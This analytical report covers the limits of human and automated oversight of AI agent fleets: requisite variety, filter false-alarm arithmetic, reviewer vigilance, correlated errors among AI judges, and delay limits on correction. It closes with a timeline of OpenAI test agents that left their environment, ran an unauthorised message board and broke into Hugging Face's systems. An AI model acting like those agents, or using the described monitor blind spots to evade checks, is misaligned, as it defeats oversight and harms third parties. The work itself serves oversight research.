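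Suppose, for example, that one of four equally likely faults affects a fleet each week and each fault needs a different remedy. Over a year, the faults have a variety of 2 × 52 = 104 bits. An annual audit that ends in one of eight verdicts has a variety of 3 bits, which leaves at least 101 bits uncontrolled.

The argument holds when faults between audits need different responses, but not if an audit leads the company to install a barrier that works against all of them. For example, if an auditor finds that agents can reach the payroll system and gets the company to disconnect it, this prevents every later payroll fault that depended on that connection. The protection lasts between audits as long as nobody reconnects the system and the agents don't find another route to it.

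Some writers on AI safety draw a more drastic conclusion from the law, that people will have to either process information much faster or give up control of advanced AI. Their thought experiment generously assumes that the AI reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem and asks for a human decision whenever it is unsure. Even so, as the system grows, it asks more questions than people can answer.

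The conclusion follows only if the number of questions that need separate human answers keeps growing. That number might level off, because many new situations may not affect anything people want to keep within bounds. People might also specify what they want in a finite set of instructions, after which the AI would need little or no supervision. Ashby's law doesn't determine which of these will happen. It does imply that requiring human approval for every decision will eventually fail if the number of decisions keeps growing, the number of people doesn't, and each decision needs its own answer.

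Ashby also claimed that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only one man-power, however total it looked, though he left this to future testing. One person's attention is certainly limited, but a dictator works through officials who make decisions of their own, and so does the head of an oversight body. The relevant variety is that of the whole organisation, minus whatever it loses when its members work against each other.

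### An attempt to turn the law into a standard

In August 2026, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, proposed a version of the law as a condition for deploying AI agents. Their framework has four layers: control theory for the individual agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, cybernetics for teams of humans and agents, and engineering operations for whole fleets. In the cybernetic layer they require

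V(human) × G ≥ V(agents),

where G is the gain from tools such as automated triage, summaries and tiered escalation. The inequality must hold at peak load. If it does not, they want the company to block the deployment, and they suggest that regulators ask to see the calculation.

A company would struggle to put numbers on the inequality. Telukunta and colleagues do not fix the unit of variety, V, and the choice makes a large difference. Starting from 16 responses, a gain of 2 gives 32 if V counts responses, but 256 if V is measured in bits, because 4 bits become 8. They acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice, and in their worked example they calculate a maturity score without putting a number on either side of the inequality.

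The right-hand side is also too broad. V(agents) covers all of the agents' behaviour, but Ashby's law concerns only disturbances, which threaten an essential variable. A thousand agents may write a million different harmless emails without creating any need for a response. Ashby's law therefore does not support the claim that unaided human oversight fails mathematically because agents' behaviour multiplies while human capacity stays fixed.

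A companion inequality has the opposite fault, because no overseer can fail it. It requires the entropy of the oversight system, H(O), to be at least H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the information that O and A share, which cannot exceed H(O). Even an overseer that never responds satisfies the inequality, because both sides are then zero.

The framework is more useful on growth. Automated deployment lets a company add agents quickly, and in the worst case every agent can affect every other. Doubling a fleet from 100 agents to 200 then raises the number of pairs whose interactions could go wrong from 4,950 to 19,900, roughly four times as many, while the team that watches them stays the same size. Telukunta and colleagues call this the zero-touch deployment paradox and conclude that companies should fund deployment and oversight together. A company can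 also limit the problem by keeping agents apart, because agents that share no data, tools or messages would not create it.

In the first of three studies accompanying the framework, AI models classified 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents by layer, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of these failures, 51 (82%) involved more than one layer. The human supervision layer was involved in 69% of the failures but was the primary cause in only two. The researchers had predicted that a material share of primary causes would lie in human supervision or in groups of agents. Those two layers together accounted for 15%, and the researchers report the prediction as unsupported.

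The 82% figure is fragile because it counts incidents with at least one secondary layer, and secondary layers are where the two companies' models agreed least. The models agreed fairly well on each case's primary classification, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the average overlap between their answers on secondary layers was only 0.17 out of 1.

The second study examined the documentation of 22 tools for running AI agents. It rated a tool's coverage of a topic as full if the documentation described one relevant mechanism in operational detail, which is a lenient standard. Eight tools had full coverage of human supervision. Three had partial coverage of interactions among agents, and none had full coverage.

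In the third study, all 35 company deployments scored in the lowest of five maturity bands. This result is less striking given the scoring method, which counted any measure a company had not publicly documented as absent. The weakest of the four layers also makes up 60% of the score, and the average of all four makes up the rest. A company with nothing documented in one layer therefore needs to average about 0.83 out of 1 in the other three to leave the lowest band. Every deployment scored zero for managing interactions among agents. The researchers had expected human supervision to be the weakest layer, so this prediction also failed.

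None of the studies measured the variety of agents or of overseers, so they do not test the inequality. They do offer some evidence that companies publish little about how they manage groups of agents.

### What to count

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle a limited tautology rather than a general law, and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to build an effective controller. Ashby agreed with part of this. He wrote that the law does not depend on experiment and is trite in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all need different camera settings obviously needs a camera with twenty settings. He thought the law became useful in large systems, where intuition is a poor guide. It is useful there only if someone has first established empirically what each response does to each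 disturbance.

The numbers also depend on how the analyst groups the disturbances. Eight kinds of fault become 8,000 if listed separately for each of 1,000 customers. The overseer's responses multiply in the same way if it can suspend editing for each customer individually. Dividing one side of the comparison more finely than the other can produce almost any result.

Grouping disturbances by the response they need avoids much of this trouble. Another of Ashby's exercises has a butler expecting one of three guests. One drinks only sherry or wine, another only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits two of the guests and gin suits the other, so two drinks cover all three possibilities and the whisky adds nothing. An overseer can draw up a similar table for the agent fleet, where "yes" means that the response would keep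 the harm within bounds:

| Disturbance | Suspend editing rights | Revoke the agent's credentials | Stop the company's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes unauthorised edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent sends false refund offers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bad instruction spreads among agents | No | No | Yes |
| A copy of an agent runs on outside servers | No | No | No |

The last row matters more than the total number of responses, because the company could add twenty more ways to restrict agents on its own servers and still have no response to a copy running elsewhere. The third row has only one "yes", and that response shuts down the whole service, so the company might look for a less disruptive one, such as isolating groups of agents from each other.

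Disturbances can also arrive together. Ashby describes a railway signalman who could easily handle any one train but must handle several at once. Eight faults, each present or absent, form 256 combinations. If the remedies work independently and the staff can apply all of them at once, eight remedies cover every combination. If only one engineer is on call, the table overstates what the staff can handle, and the company should add rows for the combinations it considers most likely or most harmful.

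No table will include every disturbance. Chin and colleagues point out that people may not know all the relevant disturbances in advance, and that a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow. An empty row is therefore a definite problem if the entries are right, but a table with no empty rows covers only the disturbances that somebody thought of.

### Matching at more than one scale

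An overseer may have enough responses in total but have them at the wrong scale. *Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) makes this point with an analogy to the human body, while comparing small specialist units with conventional armies. Muscle fibres pull together to move a limb, which lets a person dodge a car but does nothing against bacteria. Immune cells are no help in dodging a car, but they act largely on their own and can tell a bacterium from healthy tissue.

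Some researchers argue that variety at a large scale comes at the expense of variety at smaller ones. Ten reviewers who can each approve or block an action have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of response if they decide independently, but only two if they must all act together. Independent decisions work well when the problems are unrelated, such as a day of unconnected bad edits. A faulty model update that affects every agent at once calls for a coordinated response, because ten people deciding separately may stop half the agents and leave the other half running.

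Norman and Bar-Yam conclude that hierarchies suit large, uniform problems, while small, varied problems need local autonomy because details that matter locally are lost as reports move up the hierarchy. They support this with biological and military analogies and do not measure how real organisations perform. Even without those analogies, the arithmetic of the ten reviewers shows that a single total can mislead.

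An oversight body should therefore make the comparison separately for a single action, an agent, a fleet and, where relevant, a whole industry. A laboratory's safety team can block one bad edit but has no authority over a flaw in an outside model that a dozen other companies also use. A national regulator may be able to order all of them to withdraw the model, but has no practical way to deal with one bad edit. Combining their powers in one list would hide both gaps. It would also hide any problem in between that neither body can respond to, such as a fault that passes between two companies' agents.

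## Make up a shortfall with filters, sampling and automated review

Reading all 200,000 of the fleet's daily actions, at 80 per reviewer, would take 2,500 reviewers. A company with ten can reduce the variety that reaches them (attenuation) or increase the variety of responses they can make (amplification), but every method of doing either loses something.

### Six methods and what they lose

The company can restrict what its agents may do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. Like spending caps and sandboxes, such a limit reduces the useful work agents can do, since an agent that has to stop after ten steps can't be left to finish a long job overnight.

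Reviewers can also judge related actions as a group. If the 200,000 actions form 4,000 jobs of 50 actions each, and a reviewer can judge a whole job in six minutes, ten reviewers cover a fifth of the fleet's work instead of 0.4%. They may also notice harmful combinations of actions that look harmless individually, but they can easily overlook one bad action among fifty.

Random sampling estimates how often things go wrong, but it stops very few failures. It is also slow when harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, the ten reviewers would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none harmful, which would take them 37 or 38 days.

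Sorting actions by risk puts attention where harm seems most likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers for the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything run freely, as do edits inside the project folder, which people can review later through version control. A software classifier examines everything else, including commands that reach outside the project. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes a similar scale for human authority, from full autonomy on routine tasks to human decisions on high-risk ones. A tier system will miss risky actions if its designers put them in a tier that gets too little review.

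Another option is to delegate to local overseers, such as one for each department that uses the agents. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) observes that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and conjectures that long chains of command make loss of control more likely unless subordinates interpret general orders locally. However, delegation weakens the central view. If ten departments each see two bad edits, each may treat them as a local nuisance and miss the wider pattern.

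Finally, software can review everything first and send only suspicious cases to people. OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of their traffic goes unmonitored. In a fleet that takes 200,000 actions a day, 0.1% would be 200. The unmonitored traffic comes mainly from custom and local setups, so it may differ from the rest. A larger problem is that people never see the cases the software wrongly clears.

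### What a filter does to the reviewers' queue

With 20 harmful actions a day, as before, random review finds one about every 12 days, so each reviewer sees one about every 125 working days.

A filter that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 0.9 × 20 = 18 harmful actions and 0.01 × 199,980 ≈ 2,000 harmless ones each day, about 2,018 in all. The reviewers have time for 800 of these. If they pick at random, they find about 7 of the 20 harmful actions. About 11 more are flagged but not reviewed, and the filter misses the other 2.

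Better detection would hardly help. A filter that caught all 20 but still flagged 1% of harmless actions would raise the number found from about 7 to about 8. The reviewers need fewer false alarms. To read every flag, they need a false-alarm rate *f* such that

18 + 199,980*f* ≤ 800, so *f* ≤ 0.39%.

At that rate they would find 18 of the 20.

Anthropic's classifier comes close to this. It makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Applied to the fleet, with people reading the flags, its error rates would give these results:

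| Filter | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Flags a day | Harmful actions found in 800 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.08 |
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 2,018 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 17,017 | 0.9 |
| Quick check, then longer reasoning | 83% | 0.4% | 817 | 16.3 |

With the quick check, which misses the fewest harmful actions, reviewers would find less than one harmful action a day. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic does not send every flag to a person. The agent first looks for a safer route, and the system calls in a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The miss rate is also uncertain, since a measured 17% on 52 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

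Reviewers don't have to pick flags at random if the filter can rank them, but much then depends on the quality of the ranking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

In the worked example, the filter multiplies the number of harmful actions found by about 90. That figure is an average over all harmful actions, and the gain is zero for any kind of harm the filter never flags. A company using the CASE inequality to calculate requisite variety could easily make the mistake of entering 90 as the gain from tools.

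### Sampling rates with stated guarantees

So far, staffing has determined the number of checks. Statisticians can instead start from an error rate and work out which actions to check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) lets a company choose α, the share of errors it is willing to leave unaudited. The agent or separate software gives each decision a confidence score. An auditor checks every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the rest.

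The threshold moves only when an audit finds an error. If the decision scored below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα, where η is a step size the company sets. If a spot check found the error above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, so auditors check more decisions. Dividing by γ makes this step much larger because, with spot checks on 1% of decisions, each error they find represents about 100 that occurred.

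The resulting guarantee is

|share of errors left unaudited − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / *n*,

where *n* is the expected number of errors so far. It holds even if the confidence scores are poor or the agents' behaviour changes, although poor scores mean more audits.

The guarantee tightens only as *n*, the number of errors, grows, and the fleet makes few errors. Suppose the company uses half of its 800 daily reviews for spot checks, which makes γ about 0.2% and 1/γ about 500. Ignoring the other term, the guarantee narrows to within five percentage points of α only after 10,000 errors, which takes 500 days at 20 errors a day. Gibbs and colleagues say that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare. Their tests on screening unsafe model responses used two datasets with error rates of 30% and 21%, both over two thousand times the fleet's rate. The three methods stayed close to the target on one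 dataset, and two of them slightly exceeded it on the other.

For rare errors, they offer a looser target, which is the number of unaudited errors as a share of all decisions. The guarantee gets tighter as the number of decisions grows, and the fleet makes many. But a fleet that takes one harmful action in every 10,000 would meet a 0.01% target with no audits.

The method also holds the error rate fixed and lets the workload vary, so the threshold may require more audits than ten people can do. And it assumes that the auditor is always right.

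*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) instead presents a sequential auditing method for estimating how often an agent succeeds. Software predicts the result of every task, and people check a random selection in which each task's chance of being chosen is known. The method weights each correction in inverse proportion to that chance. If the software predicts 90% success, the true rate is 80% and people check a tenth of the tasks, the checked tasks will on average show that the prediction is ten points too high. Weighting each correction by ten extends it to the whole set and brings the estimate down to 80% on average. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the software's predictions are.

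Human reviewers should check most often where the outcome is least certain. For a type of task with success rate *m*, the best checking rate is proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), subject to a minimum. If half of all database migrations succeed and 99% of small edits do, reviewers should check migrations about five times as often. A pilot round of random checks provides the first estimates of *m*.

Managers will look at the results as they come in and stop when these seem decisive, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In a simulation of 200 streams of 3,000 tasks each, with a look after every task, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of streams. The intervals that Ameur and colleagues recommend contained it at every look in 99.5% of streams, but were wider. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive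 Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related method that also keeps the long-run share of human audits within a fixed budget, which would suit a company with a fixed staff.

The guarantee on repeated looks applies to one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks, so a company that updates its agents every month has to start a new estimate every month. The guarantee also fails if human verdicts are mistaken, and the mathematics provides no way to detect those mistakes.

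### How well people supervise automation

Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. When the system usually behaves well, the supervisor spends most of the time monitoring and rarely intervenes. Bainbridge (1983) identified a problem with this arrangement in process plants, where designers automated normal running and expected an operator to take over when something went wrong. The more the system does by itself, the less practice and awareness operators have when they have to take over.

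According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on vigilance has consistently found that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. A filter helps with this problem as well as with the shortfall, because it shows reviewers harmful actions more often. In the worked example, each reviewer goes from seeing one harmful action every 125 days to seeing about two every three days.

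Anthropic tested the vigilance of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. The researchers swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers which behaviour was being measured. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

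People caught few of the commands that the software missed. Of the 116 it let through, they refused 6, or 5%, well below their overall refusal rate. Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with the software alone.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated reviewer the default in a product it sells. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose, and a trained reviewer might do better. Still, the gap is very large. Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This somewhat supports asking people fewer and larger questions, although a user may reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

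People do not automatically check more carefully when they have time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, failed a visible test in others, and in the rest contained a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

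Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect. But if good checks do take 10.8 minutes, the fleet's ten reviewers can make about 440 a day instead of 800. The effect of seeing a visible failure also seemed to fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group is small, and the researchers found no overall benefit from having seen a visible failure earlier.

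If the fleet's auditors recognised only 39% of errors, as these participants did with silent defects, a guarantee that only 10% of errors go unaudited would still let about 65% through. In the worked example, reviewers would recognise fewer than 3 of the 7 harmful actions that reach them each day.

Evidence on whether supervisors lose skill comes mostly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced software that detects growths. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. By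 contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners who trained with such software did better in their later colonoscopies, but it followed only six doctors. It is therefore reasonable for an oversight body to worry about skill loss, though the effect has not yet been measured well.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that managers enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and ask them to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. It also recommends planting known errors to see who catches them. Twenty planted errors a day would use 2.5% of the fleet's review capacity and give the company a direct measure of its reviewers' attention, which it otherwise lacks. Mitchell and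 colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may misuse the scores. The paper bases its recommendations on earlier research and does not test the measures together on people who oversee agents.

### Who checks the automated reviewer

Software that replaces tired human reviewers can also make mistakes, and *Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in measuring its accuracy. Measuring an automated reviewer's accuracy requires the right answers. If these come from a stronger automated reviewer, somebody has to measure that reviewer's accuracy too.

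Spot checks by people can end the regress in principle, but they are slow. The filter in the worked example passes about 198,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. Reviewers who checked 100 of these at random each day would find a harmful one about every 1,000 days. Planting harmful actions is a much faster way to estimate the filter's miss rate. If the company plants 100 and the filter misses 10, its miss rate on actions of that kind is probably between about 5% and 17%. The estimate is of little use for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

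A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three automated judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. A company that tested its reviewer on short jobs would badly overestimate its accuracy on long ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Errors with a common cause like this can recur whenever the same situation arises.

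Using several automated reviewers works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose the company runs two filters, each with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and sends an action to human reviewers only when both flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, they share only about 20 false alarms a day, so the human reviewers can read every flagged action and find about 16 of the 20 harmful ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the filters share about 1,130 false alarms, which is again more than the human reviewers can read, and they find about 12 harmful actions. That is still more than the 7 they find with one filter, but the correlation removes much of the benefit of adding the second.

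The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time. All the same, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The researchers convert *n* judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

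*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which for these three is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine, whose best member outperformed the whole panel.

It is less clear why models share errors. They may have learned from much of the same data, and developers train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. But in experiments by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company, so buying a second reviewer from a competitor may achieve little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)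 found shared errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow, so the problem may be getting worse.

Mixing strong and weak models adds independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the weaker judges also made more errors of their own. A company therefore has to test combinations on cases with known answers before choosing one. The judges in these experiments compared written responses, and correlations between reviewers could be higher or lower when they review agents'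 actions.

The most independent check may be one that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The fleet's owner can compare the database's log with the changes customers asked for, or count complaints about wrong records. These checks cover only some harms and often come late, but they aren't affected by errors that several models share.

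## Time the loop from first sign to effective action

With the best filter in the worked example, ten reviewers would find about 16 of the 20 harmful actions the fleet takes each day. How much harm this prevents depends on how soon someone acts on the findings. A correct response can come too late to help, and sometimes the delay makes it harmful. Control theory gives limits on delay for both cases, though they are only rough bounds for an institution.

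### Four parts of the delay

Loop delay has four parts. The first, detection, ends when the signs of trouble meet the overseer's threshold for action. The second, interpretation, ends when someone responsible knows what the signs mean. The third, decision, ends with an order, and the fourth ends when that order has changed what the governed system does.

Suppose a faulty update doubles the fleet's unauthorised changes to customer records from 20 a day, the most the risk committee allows, to 40. With the original 800 random checks a day, reviewers will catch an average of 1.12 cases a week. The rule for suspending editing rights requires at least two in one week. The chance of that is 31% each week, so the rule takes a little over three weeks to trigger on average.

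| Part of the delay | Ends when | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Reviewers confirm a second case in one week | 23 days |
| Understanding | The duty manager traces the edits to the update | 1 day |
| Deciding | The duty manager orders a suspension | 2 hours |
| Taking effect | The database's log shows that the edits have stopped | 1 hour |

The last three times are assumptions. With these figures, a manager who decided instantly would save two hours out of about 24 days. Adding a filter would save far more, because the reviewers would probably confirm two cases on the first day. Understanding would then take the longest, so the company would gain most by giving the duty manager a better record of recent changes.

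Small delays also add up inside automated systems. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) analyse machines whose controller an AI agent can adjust or replace while they run. They sum the delays from computing, using tools, switching strategy and revising goals. Without delay, such a machine recovers from a disturbance at some rate γ. With a total delay of up to τ, the rate they can guarantee falls to γ − βτ, where β measures how much delay harms the machine. If that rate is zero or less, they can no longer guarantee that the machine will recover.

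Delay also limits how often the agent may switch strategies. The average time between switches must exceed ln ν / (γ − βτ), where ν measures how much a switch can unsettle the machine. In one simulated example, the minimum is 1.3 seconds with no delay. A delay that made βτ half of γ would double it to 2.6 seconds. The condition is conservative, so a machine that breaks it may still be stable. It also comes from equations that nobody has for a company or a regulator. Still, it suggests that an overseer with slow information should change its rules less often, so that it can see the effect of one change before making another.

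### How late correction causes swings

Suppose a manager wants to keep the reviewers' backlog at 1,000 flagged actions, because a larger backlog delays responses and a smaller one leaves reviewers idle. Let *x* be the number of flags above 1,000. The manager adjusts the flow of new flags so that the backlog shrinks each day by a fraction *k* of the excess, but works from figures that are *d* days old. Then

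dx/dt = −k x(t − d).

The excess would gradually disappear if the figures were current. Because they are *d* days old, the manager keeps cutting for *d* days after the backlog has fallen below 1,000, then overshoots in the other direction.

To find the limit, look for swings that neither grow nor shrink, such as x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives

ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωd),

which holds at every moment if ωd = π/2 and ω = k. The product *kd* is then π/2. Below that value the swings die out, and above it each one is larger than the last, so the loop is stable only if

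0 < kd < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

If the manager corrects half of the excess each day, figures that are two days old give kd = 1, and the backlog settles after some overshooting. Figures that are four days old give kd = 2, and the swings grow. The manager can stop this growth by using figures no more than 3.1 days old, or by keeping the four-day-old figures and correcting less than 39% of the excess each day. Below about 9% a day, the backlog would return to 1,000 without overshooting.

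When the first correction seems to have no effect, an anxious manager may order a bigger one, which raises *k* when the delay makes it better to wait. But waiting works only if the problem does not grow in the meantime.

### Harm that grows while the overseer waits

Now suppose that a harm grows at a rate *a* in proportion to its own size, as when each compromised account helps an attacker reach others. An overseer that corrects in proportion to the last reported size faces

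dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − d).

The correction *k* must be larger than *a*, or growth will outrun it. It must also be small enough to avoid growing swings. Swings of constant size require a = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd), and dividing the second equation by the first gives

tan(ωd) / (ωd) = 1 / (ad).

For ωd between 0 and π/2, the left-hand side is always greater than 1, so a solution exists there only if *ad* is less than 1. As *ad* approaches 1, the strongest safe correction falls towards *a*, which is also the weakest useful correction. When *ad* reaches 1, no correction is both safe and useful, so proportional correction can't stabilise the harm.

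A harm that grows at rate *a* doubles every ln 2 / *a*. The condition ad < 1 therefore means that the delay must be less than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. For a harm that doubles every three days, the usable range of corrections narrows quickly:

| Loop delay | Weakest correction that works, per day | Strongest correction that works, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 23% of the reported size | 143% |
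| 2 days | 23% | 65% |
| 3 days | 23% | 39% |
| 4 days | 23% | 26% |
| 5 days | None | None |

The loop can take at most 4.3 days. A four-day loop works in theory, but the overseer would have to keep its correction between 23% and 26% a day, and few institutions know the strength of their own responses that precisely. A five-day loop fails however strong the correction is, and the harm grows 2^(5/3) ≈ 3.2-fold before the first response takes effect.

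A complete stop is different because it does not depend on the reported size. If it ends all growth at once, it works after any delay, but the delay determines how much harm has already happened. Suppose ten accounts are compromised at the first sign, the number doubles every three days, and the company's bound is 20. A stop within three days keeps the total within the bound, while a stop after five days leaves about 32 accounts compromised. An overseer with a reliable stop should therefore compare its delay with the time left before the harm reaches the bound. An overseer that can only adjust and persuade must also keep its delay within 1.44 doubling times.

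Some harms are immediate. Once an agent has published a confidential file, the damage may be complete, and only a barrier set up beforehand would have helped.

Prediction can relax the limit. An overseer that knows the growth rate can multiply the last reported size by e^(ad) to estimate the present size, then allow for corrections it has ordered that do not yet show in the figures. Without that allowance, it will correct the same problem twice. With an exact model, the overseer can respond as if there were no delay, and the limit of 1.44 doubling times disappears.

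If the overseer's model is inexact, its prediction errors grow with the delay. Suppose the overseer believes a harm doubles every four days when it doubles every three. After five days, the harm has grown 3.2-fold, but the overseer predicts 2.4-fold growth, a quarter too low. After 15 days, the harm has grown 32-fold, and the prediction of about 13-fold is 58% too low. Mistakes in the original count grow too, since every case the report missed has become 32 by then. The forecast also misses any fault that began after the report. Prediction can therefore help an overseer that is somewhat too slow, but not one several doubling times behind.

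### How much information the loop needs

A report can be prompt and still contain too little information. The data-rate theorem, which control theorists developed around 2000, sets a minimum information rate for feedback on a system that grows when left alone. To keep the harm bounded, feedback must carry more than one bit per doubling time, or more than a / ln 2 bits per unit of time, where a is the growth rate.

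Suppose the overseer knows the number of accounts affected by a harm to within a range of 100. One doubling time later, growth has widened that range to 200. One bit of information, such as a yes-or-no answer to whether the number is in the upper half, cuts the range back to 100. One bit per doubling time therefore only keeps the uncertainty constant. With less, the uncertainty grows without limit, and the overseer can't know how large a correction to make, however well it designs the reports.

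A monthly report that rates a risk as red, amber or green carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits every 30 days. Stabilising a harm that doubles every three days takes more than 10 bits over the same period, so no policy based only on these reports can do it. A four-level rating every three days would carry up to 2 bits per doubling time, which passes this test. Errors reduce the information a report carries. For example, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 11% of the time carries only about half a bit. If several harms grow independently, their information requirements add up.

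A company's own monitoring team will usually meet this minimum easily, even though random checks yield little information for the effort. The minimum is harder to meet for a board or regulator that receives a short summary every quarter. Even a body that meets it may fail to keep control, because the information can still arrive too late.

### OpenAI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had not intended them to leave their test environment. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

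| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file, the start of an unauthorised message board |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that the evaluation need not stop |
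| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
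| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish their reviews |

Earlier accounts give slightly different dates. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, places the escape around 9 July and its discovery on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI's technical report, published after its investigation, dates renewed internet access to 8 July and the alert to 19 July. It also records a separate agent reaching the internet late on 9 July, which may explain why the earlier paper gives that date for the escape.

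OpenAI staff saw unauthorised activity in May and June, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July. Two accurate accounts therefore seem to disagree about when the company found out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals the company missed.

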